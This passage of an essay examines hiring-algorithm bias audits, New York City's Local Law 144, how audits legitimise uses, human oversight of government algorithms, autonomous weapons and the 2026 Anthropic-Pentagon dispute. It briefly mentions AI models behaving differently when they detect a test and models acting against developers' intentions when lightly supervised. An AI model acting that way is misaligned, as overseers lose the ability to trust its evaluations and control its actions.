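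Wilson and colleagues had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games measure real abilities or predict job performance. They excluded customised models and could not make claims about later versions. They did not audit the company's yearly checks on how its models treated real applicants.

pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to Northeastern University, the auditors' employer, and paid all of it before it received the findings. The auditors kept their choice of tests secret from the company. They could publish unfavourable results, provided they first gave the company 30 days to fix any problem. The contract, budget and final report are public on the auditors' page, *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which Christo Wilson, who led the audit, promised not to work for a competitor.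 Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

These protections made the finding more trustworthy but no broader. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* later paraphrased Frida Polli of pymetrics as saying the company had hired the university team to ensure its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". The auditors had checked whether the models met the rule before release, using a reference group of past players with equal numbers from each ethnic group. They had not studied what happened to job applicants.

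In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied records from pymetrics of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all the applications, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more would have been recommended.

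The auditors had answered a different question from the study's, so the study does not show that they made a mistake. Applicants for a particular job may differ from a general reference group, so a model can pass a test on one group and fail it on the other. Wilson and colleagues had recognised this risk and thought the company's checks on real applicants were a reasonable protection against it, but they had not audited those checks.

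Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination. It can justify an investigation, in which an employer may be able to show that the tool serves a legitimate business need. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the recommended applicants would have done the work, and most applicants had not stated their race.

Unfavourable findings can be reported without their limits too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported the study under a headline that also described over 25 per cent of Black applicants as "tainted by bias". That figure is a share of applications, not of people, and the researchers had measured unequal outcomes that call for scrutiny.

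### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

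The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, then:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

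The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone suing under federal discrimination law. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

No one has to show that the tool predicts job performance, either. A program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample, although it would be useless to the employer. Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found something close to the coin toss in at least one audit, where the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

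The city also lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide large differences. In this invented example, the same tool screens applicants for two employers:

| Employer | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

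Either employer could publish the bottom row, although the tool fails the four-fifths rule at both. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's own sample calculation appears to merge data in this way.

Missing information makes the ratios even less certain. Suppose 25 more people apply in the first example without stating their sex, and all of them are women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 32 per cent and the ratio to 0.64. If it advanced them all, the women's selection rate would be higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. They calculated that 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group being compared. They considered this assumption unlikely to hold, and the figure fell to 28 per cent when they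 assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

Despite these gaps, people described the audits in sweeping terms. When the law took effect, some news reports said it required companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which this auditor had failed anyone. Before the law took effect, the recruiting company RippleMatch (2023) announced that it had "passed the bias audit unanimously and with no exceptions".

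pymetrics again shows how the wording can grow. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City* (2023), the audit firm gave its opinion that the company had prepared its bias testing and results in line with set criteria. Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary posted on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, explains that a yearly audit by the same firm "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An audit can satisfy Local Law 144's requirement to have an audit. It cannot ensure that a tool complies with federal discrimination law, which applies to each employer's actual decisions.

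### Compliance and enforcement

Most employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports after more than a year of searching, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

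These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and an employer that decides its tool is not covered has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit is exempt or breaking the law.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Before the law existed, O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turned ORCAA down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem they could not fix. An employer that expects a bad ratio has a similar reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. Still, 53 per cent of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unwelcome figures.

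Enforcement has been weak. As of their 2025 paper, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a less authoritative source, reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. It also reports that the city has promised more proactive enforcement. In January 2026 DLA Piper thought the criticism might lead to stricter enforcement and advised employers to prepare.

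The law has probably had little effect on how widely employers use hiring tools. None of these studies compares use before and after it took effect, so this judgement rests on indirect evidence. Few employers visibly follow the law and the city rarely enforces it, so it is unlikely to have kept many tools out of use. Use also had little room to grow, since over 90 per cent of American employers already use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to a finding that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

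The law may have had more effect on what employers say about their tools. An employer criticised for using one can now cite a legally required audit, even if it used data from other companies. But without the published figures, researchers could not have exposed the audits' weaknesses.

### Keeping the claim as narrow as the finding

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of information to accompany every AI evaluation. Evaluators would justify their methods, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. They would also report six things:

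- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date;
- how they evaluated it and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, time, money and computing power they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can seek corrections.

The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Such a card would help a careful buyer, but it could not reveal a problem the evaluators had missed, such as a model behaving differently when it detects a test.

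The HireVue case suggests that fuller reporting is not enough. ORCAA put the audit's main limits on the first two pages of its report, but the press release still called the audited case representative. A company needs to state what the auditor did not test wherever it quotes the result. This could be as short as "This audit did not examine custom assessments or whether scores predict job performance." Adding it would take almost no effort, and a company that left it out would be easier to accuse of misleading its customers.

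The claim could also come with a rating of how strong its evidence is. Brundage and colleagues designed four assurance levels to provide such ratings for companies developing the most advanced AI. They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for these companies. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which requires more access to private information.

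However, readers may misread a single level in the same way as a pass. Under this scheme, a higher level generally means stronger evidence and a broader examination of the company. A customer might take "level 2" as a grade for safety, when it describes how thoroughly the auditors checked. Auditors could conclude with a high level of assurance that a company's practices are poor. The level therefore needs to appear beside the auditors' conclusion.

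Expiry dates are meant to keep people from applying an old result to a new version. Local Law 144 already sets one, but Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of their 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so a recent date did not guarantee recent evidence. A tool may also change before its audit expires. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators name the events that make a result obsolete, such as substantial retraining or a change in how people use the system. This works only if someone tells customers when such an event has happened, and the vendor, who would know first, has a reason not to tell them.

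Other remedies would improve the finding itself. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate impact ratios for each position, which would reveal differences that pooling hides. But many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable figure. Even in their very large dataset, only 772 of 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Auditors could publish separate ratios where they have enough data and state how many positions they left out. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to submit every audit to a public register and keep old versions available, so that buyers could see whether a tool had changed since its last audit.

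Auditors are often best placed to correct an exaggerated claim, but they need the freedom to do so. The pymetrics auditors had secured the right to speak publicly about their work, but when The Markup asked O'Neil about HireVue's use of the ORCAA audit, she replied that she could not comment.

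## Objections to a flaw and objections to a use

An honest test, accurately reported, can still leave an important objection unanswered. Suppose landlords use software that predicts which applicants will fall behind on the rent. Tenants' groups show that it wrongly flags immigrants twice as often as other applicants. The company fixes the fault, an auditor confirms the fix, and everyone who quotes the audit states its limits. This answers critics who objected to the unequal errors, but not those who think nobody should be denied a home because of a prediction.

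These two critics differ on whether they would still object if the system worked perfectly, meaning that it made no mistakes, for any group of people, at the task its owners had set. An objection is contingent if it would disappear in that case, and one of principle if it would remain.

An objection of principle need not be absolute or correct. A critic may hold one and still accept the use in an emergency. It also need not be a deep moral claim. If the complaint is that no law authorises a system, a new law could answer it but better performance could not. Some objections grow stronger as a system improves. A camera network that recognises everyone at a protest takes away more people's anonymity than one that recognises half of them.

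In the earlier formula for a tool's net value, contingent objections concern failures (p and s), while many objections of principle concern the harm a working system does (c). Other objections of principle don't fit the formula, because people who claim a right not to be searched are not asking officials to weigh the search's harms against its benefits.

### A Mulching Proposal

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire about this distinction. In it, an imaginary company called Logan-Nolan Industries grinds old people into food. Its software searches social media and communications records for people with few social ties, then estimates from photographs whether they are over 60. Drones collect those who qualify. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks researchers to make the software fair, accountable and transparent, the three standards many researchers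 used at the time to judge algorithms.

The researchers find that the software selects 44.6 per cent of cisgender white men, but 11.2 per cent of cisgender African-American women and under 4 per cent of transgender and non-binary people of any race. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the rate for every group is then between 41 and 57 per cent. To make the system accountable, the drone gives each person ten seconds to contest the decision, and relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. To make it transparent, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, and a public website lets people try the model on their own photographs.

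In the paper's figures, the rate for white men does not change, so the company has made its system fair by selecting more people from almost every other group. A simple average across the 30 groups rises from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent, but an auditor who measured only the differences between groups would record a great improvement.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a sequel, applies the joke to the newer goal of making AI models reflect the values of many different communities. Its product can adapt to each society's views about whom to mulch, whether the old, women or immigrants. Consulting more people about the selection does not help those who are mulched.

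The satire shows that a system can meet all three standards and still be monstrous. But it is not evidence that real audits lead people to accept bad uses, because no audit would persuade anyone to accept the use it describes. Real disputes are usually about systems that do some good, and reasonable people disagree about whether to use them.

### The legitimation argument

Critics of real systems fear a subtler version of the same process. Their argument has four steps:

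1. People who oppose a use attack a flaw in the system, because a flaw is easier to prove than a moral claim.
2. The developer repairs the flaw.
3. Officials and the public take the repair as an answer to the critics.
4. The deeper objection loses its hearing, and the use goes ahead.

The first step is plausible because a journalist can print an error rate and a lawyer can cite it in court, while the claim that a government should not score its citizens has no number attached. In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum complain that researchers and companies have seized on versions of fairness that can be expressed mathematically. They think this has narrowed the imagination of lawyers, ethicists and journalists as well.

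Powles and Nissenbaum see three problems with the focus on bias. First, bias has social causes that engineers cannot remove by adjusting software. Second, reducing bias can do harm. If a facial recognition system works badly on women of colour, they argue, adding more of their faces to the training data merely recruits designers to perfect a tool of surveillance. Third, the effort distracts people from asking whether anyone should build the system, and who should decide. Powles and Nissenbaum want the public to keep the power to stop automated systems that seriously harm society.

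Nabil Hassein, a software developer, had already made the point about facial recognition in more personal terms in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017). Hassein accepts the research showing that the software often fails to detect Black people's faces, but rejects the usual remedy of training it on more Black faces. Hassein argues that the police and companies that control the technology will use it against Black people, who therefore have no reason to want it to recognise them better and should instead demand that the police stop using it.

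Hassein's objection would get stronger if the software improved, so no accuracy test could answer it. But the objection depends on who controls the software, so somebody who shares Hassein's distrust of the police might accept the same program for unlocking a phone. An objection to a use is often an objection to a particular user, and a buyer who reads only that "the bias problem is solved" will miss both kinds of objection.

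None of these writers measured how often a repair leads to wider use. Their third and fourth steps are predictions about how officials and the public react, and the opposite reaction is also possible. A report of a flaw may introduce a system to people who had never heard of it, and some of them may then oppose it altogether.

### Human oversight as a repair

Government algorithms provide some evidence on the third step. When people worry that an algorithm will make mistakes or ignore individual circumstances, governments often respond by requiring a human to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and some leave the final decision to officials. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can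 overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too heavily.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. The evidence comes from several fields:

- People tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and training does not eliminate the habit.
- Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.
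- American judges have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
- In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors.

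However, Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's errors. Better design may also help. For example, people use an algorithm's advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it.

Green's second claim is that oversight rules legitimise the algorithms they fail to correct. The best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to a fair process, but it let judges consult the scores at sentencing only if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the program. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

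Green finds this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, but the court's worries about fairness remain if the score is allowed to change one. The case supports the third step of the legitimation argument unusually well, because the court gave the safeguard as a reason for permitting the use. But it does not show what the court would have done if nobody had offered it the safeguard.

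Officials can also use oversight to claim credit and avoid blame. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called its results only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Green goes further and argues that oversight would legitimise unjust algorithms even if it worked, because an official who caught every error would make it harder for critics to say that the government should not use the algorithm at all. This version of the legitimation argument does not depend on the safeguard failing, and there is much less evidence for it. The research on deference and bad overrides shows that this safeguard often fails, but not how the public would react if it succeeded.

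### Replies to the argument

The most obvious reply is that people whom the flaw harms today have a claim to the repair. In the earlier example of a welfare fraud tool, 10,000 claimants wrongly lose their payments each year, and the repair would spare 8,000 of them if the number of checks stayed the same. An activist who opposed the repair because those 8,000 cases help turn the public against the tool would be using the claimants for a political end. The claimants have not agreed to lose their payments for the campaign, and many may not share its aim.

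Many objections can also be taken at face value. A parent who refuses to put a child in a driverless taxi because it might crash is usually worried about crashes. Critics who treat every such worry as a sign of deeper hostility misrepresent the people they claim to speak for. They also give the developer less reason to fix anything, since no repair would count in its favour.

These replies are very strong against anyone who wants a faulty system to keep running. But most opponents want the authorities to switch it off, which would protect the claimants from its errors without making the use respectable. The welfare agency could suspend the tool now and check claims by hand, although its staff would make mistakes too. The choice is hard when the agency will not suspend the tool, because the claimants then need it repaired. A campaigner who values their interests has to support the repair while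 still opposing the tool.

Responsibility for the repair also depends on who is involved. The agency is doing the harm, so it has a duty to stop. An outside researcher who declines to help does not wrong the claimants in the same way, unless perhaps nobody else could do the work. Trying to prevent others from making the repair is worse than declining to help.

The replies are much weaker when the flaw has kept the system out of use altogether, because there is then no existing harm for the repair to stop. The repair may still do a great deal of good if the new use would save lives, but its defenders have to argue for the use itself. The legitimation argument is therefore most serious when a flaw is the main thing preventing a use.

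Critics can partly protect themselves by stating early that they would object even to a perfect system, as Hassein did. A developer who later announces a repair cannot then plausibly present it as an answer to them. However, they may lose allies who care only about the flaw, and they give up some of the persuasive power of a simple number.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a hard test of the distinction because people oppose them for both kinds of reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites the American military's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If the weapon is supervised, an operator can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen.

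The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of a target where a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger when a comrade dies, and it may combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians.

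Arkin compared machines with real soldiers and did not require the machines to be perfect. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, refusing to use it leads to more civilian deaths. The same standard can also justify keeping machines out of use, and Arkin has supported a moratorium until they meet it. But his claim that they could meet it was a prediction about future technology, and an enemy will try to deceive the machine in ways that its designers did not test.

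Many opponents would object even if Arkin proved right. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine should not have the power to decide whether a human lives or dies. On this view, people have a right to have another person consider whether to kill them, because a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life.

A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that an artillery shell cannot consider the people it kills either, and that a civilian would presumably rather survive than be killed by a human decision. Opponents reply that the person who fires the shell has at least judged that particular attack. The two sides then disagree about how close to the killing the human decision has to be. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",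 which a commander can satisfy by deciding how, when, where and why to deploy a weapon that may then choose its own targets.

The objection from accountability is harder to classify. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime that nobody intended or could have foreseen, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. A perfect weapon would commit no such crimes, so by the test above this objection looks contingent. But real weapons will improve without becoming perfect, and their remaining errors may be rarer and harder to foresee, so holding anyone responsible for each one could become more difficult.

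| Objection | What happens if the weapon never mistakes its target |
|---|---|
| It will kill civilians by accident | Disappears |
| Nobody can fairly answer for its crimes | Mostly disappears, but may persist as long as some errors remain |
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | Remains |
| Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will start wars more readily | Remains, and may grow |

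The directive's testing rules address the first of these objections and bear on the second. In its 2023 version, it requires the military to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test it under realistic conditions. The tests have to give sufficient confidence that the weapon:

- works as expected against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures;
- completes its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stops or asks an operator for further instructions;
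- is robust enough to keep both the likelihood and the consequences of failures low.

Engineers must test the system again after significant changes, including changes from machine learning. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Certain human-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attack do not need this approval.

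Passing the tests is therefore part of a licence in the legal sense. The officials who give approval must also consider the laws of war and could refuse a weapon for reasons unrelated to its performance. But the directive does not require them to ask whether a weapon that passed every test should exist, because it is based on the assumption that some autonomous weapons are acceptable.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

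In a public dispute in 2026 with the American Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, Anthropic relied on both kinds of objection. Its Claude models had passed several official checks before the department began using them on its classified networks. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work, and in June 2025 the government gave Claude its highest security authorisations for unclassified data. These checks covered the security of the company and its cloud services, not whether Claude could safely choose whom to attack.

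Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, giving a different kind of reason for each use. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". AI could combine scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a full picture of anyone's life, and Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. This is an objection of principle, because an AI system that carried out such surveillance perfectly would be more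 dangerous than one that often made mistakes.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons for reasons that could change. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The weapons would also need oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the department had not accepted.

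In private, Anthropic gave both kinds of reason. The court order shows that the company also warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is an objection to a flaw. Better engineering could fix that flaw without resolving the objection to surveillance.

Amodei's claim about reliability was plausible, although he cited no published failure rate. The court treated as undisputed that models like Claude can act against their developers' intentions, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and, by an account the government did not dispute, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He did not argue that Claude was ready to control weapons. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public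 evidence that the department was using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

The department's reply was mostly about who should set the limits. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate limits. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

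In comments reported by SecurityWeek, Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, gave a more practical reason. He said he had put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and received an exception for each, but nobody could predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years. The two sides remember the missile scenario differently. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration said Amodei had told the department to check with Anthropic during such an attack, while sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

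On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the department's terms. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a government victory in a separate case on 25 September.

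That second case depended on a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that two of the three judges thought the law covered a supplier that shapes how its product behaves, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it covered only deceptive sabotage and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November.

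### What remains when reliability improves

If a company refuses a use because the system is unreliable, its objection no longer applies once the system becomes reliable. Amodei's statement set no threshold for reliability, so Anthropic and the department could disagree for years about whether a newer Claude was reliable enough. Anthropic would know the model best, but it would also have a commercial reason to judge the model ready. The department could run its own tests under the directive and declare the question settled.

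Models would probably become reliable at some tasks before others. A model might be able to identify missiles approaching a ship at sea long before it could tell a combatant from a civilian in a crowded town. If Anthropic did offer an exception for missile defence, it was already distinguishing between tasks in this way. It would then stop refusing one use at a time, without any single step looking like a change of policy.

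A better model would not remove all of Anthropic's reasons for refusing. Meeting Amodei's demand for oversight and safeguards depends partly on military rules and on who can stop the weapon, which Anthropic's engineers cannot fix by training. The objection to mass surveillance would remain in full. But Anthropic would no longer side with people who think a machine should never decide to kill, and if the department had accepted its research offer, Anthropic would have been helping to bring about that shift. This would not make Anthropic dishonest, since Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove necessary.

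Anthropic still had good reasons to argue from reliability. Its staff know more than a general does about how Claude fails. Amodei told the department in a January email that the company's proposals came from this knowledge and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. If a company refuses on moral grounds, people can ask why its executives should decide how a democracy fights. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that those most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations".

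That is a good argument for letting elected officials decide which uses are acceptable, but "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to whatever existing law happens to allow. Congress has not legislated on how reliable the military's AI models must be. If the law has not caught up with a technology, as Amodei claims about surveillance, a promise to obey the law does little to settle which uses are acceptable.

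### Taking part or refusing

Evaluators face a similar choice when somebody asks them to test a system for a use they oppose. *A Mulching Proposal*, by Keyes and colleagues, raises the charge that researchers who work with a company on such a use become collaborators in the wartime sense and give its actions scientific approval. Refusing keeps an evaluator's name off the product, but how it affects the use depends on what the customer would do without the evaluation.

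Suppose a border agency asks a research group to check whether lie-detection software works equally well on travellers of every nationality. The group would object to the software even if it worked perfectly, and it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the software will pass. The agency will adopt the software if it passes and drop it if it fails.

| What the agency does if the group refuses | Chance of adoption if the group refuses | Chance of adoption if the group tests |
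|---|---|---|
| Waits, because it will not act without a test | 0% | 70% |
| Probably buys the software untested | 90% | 70% |
| Hires a more lenient evaluator | 95% | 70% |

In the first case, the group's work could enable the use it opposes, so it has a strong reason to refuse. In the other two, testing makes adoption less likely. This reasoning depends heavily on a failed evaluation stopping the agency. If the agency ignores bad results, as companies appear to have done with many adverse findings about leading AI models, the group can no longer prevent the use by testing and may only lend its name to it.

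Some people will not help with something they think is wrong, even if a less scrupulous person will take their place, and this is a reasonable position for an individual. A refusal can also draw attention to the deeper objection. Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal did not keep AI away from the military, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some lawmakers then called on Congress to set rules. Anthropic also lost its defence business by refusing, and few evaluators could afford such a loss.

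An evaluator who takes part can reduce the risk of legitimising the software's use by setting two conditions. It could require the agency to print, beside any result, that the test did not assess whether border guards should question travellers in this way. It could also insist on measuring some of the harm the software does even when it works, such as how many truthful travellers have to answer intimate questions before the machine clears them. An agency that rejects both conditions probably wants the test mainly for the reassurance it provides.

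### Deciding on the use before testing

Green proposes that a government agency should have to explain in writing why using an algorithm for important decisions is appropriate before adopting it. The agency would first consider whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of human rights, that no improvement in accuracy could excuse. If not, it would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would have to provide evidence for any claim that human oversight will catch mistakes. The agency could use the algorithm only after a public review had approved its case.

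Under this scheme, governments could let a trustworthy algorithm make decisions that follow fixed rules, but they would not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need judgement. Between these extremes, people would make most decisions and use algorithms only where research showed a benefit. Green does not want governments to reject algorithms altogether.

The main advantage of asking whether to use a system before anyone tests it is that an impressive result cannot distract from the question. An agency that has already bought software and seen it pass will be reluctant to hear that it should never have wanted it. Asking first also saves the cost of testing systems that nobody should use. The EU's AI Act takes this approach with the few practices it bans outright.

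The order is hard to follow when the facts affect the moral judgement. Somebody might oppose autonomous weapons if they killed as many civilians as soldiers do, but accept them if they killed a tenth as many. That person needs Arkin's prediction tested before deciding. Officials could handle such cases by writing down in advance which results would change their minds and which would not, so that testing informs the decision without replacing it.

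General-purpose models pose a different problem. The Pentagon had put Claude on its networks for many tasks before the argument over two uses began, and Michael doubted that anyone could list the rest in advance. Officials could still name the few uses that need separate approval and leave the others open, roughly as Anthropic's two restrictions did by contract.

A public review can also reach the wrong answer. Voters may approve of surveillance that falls mainly on a minority, and an agency may learn to write justifications as routinely as hospitals learned to produce paperwork for their auditors. Public review still has a limited advantage over present practice, because somebody with public authority has to defend the use openly and opponents can object before the system is running.

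Governments have begun to negotiate such a decision about autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the lack of a mandate to write a treaty.

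The drafters could act on either kind of objection. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and, separately, banning the use of autonomous weapons against people. Engineers could make a weapon predictable enough to fall outside the first ban, but the second would apply however well the weapon worked.

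## Police facial recognition in Britain and the United States

Nabil Hassein warned that the police would use better recognition of Black faces against Black people. Researchers measured facial recognition's lower accuracy on Black faces, companies then fixed much of the problem, and British police now scan millions of faces a year. This sequence fits the warning, but it does not show that the fix caused the growth in scanning.

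The best-known measurements are of a simpler task than the one police use facial recognition for. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. The products' overall error rates were 6 to 12 per cent. For lighter-skinned men the rate was at most 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women it was between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent.

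In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies.

| Product | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

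All three companies named in the first study had improved, although IBM's product still misjudged about one darker-skinned woman in six. The two companies not named in it did roughly as badly as those three had at first. This suggests that public criticism sped up the improvements, but five companies are too few to be sure.

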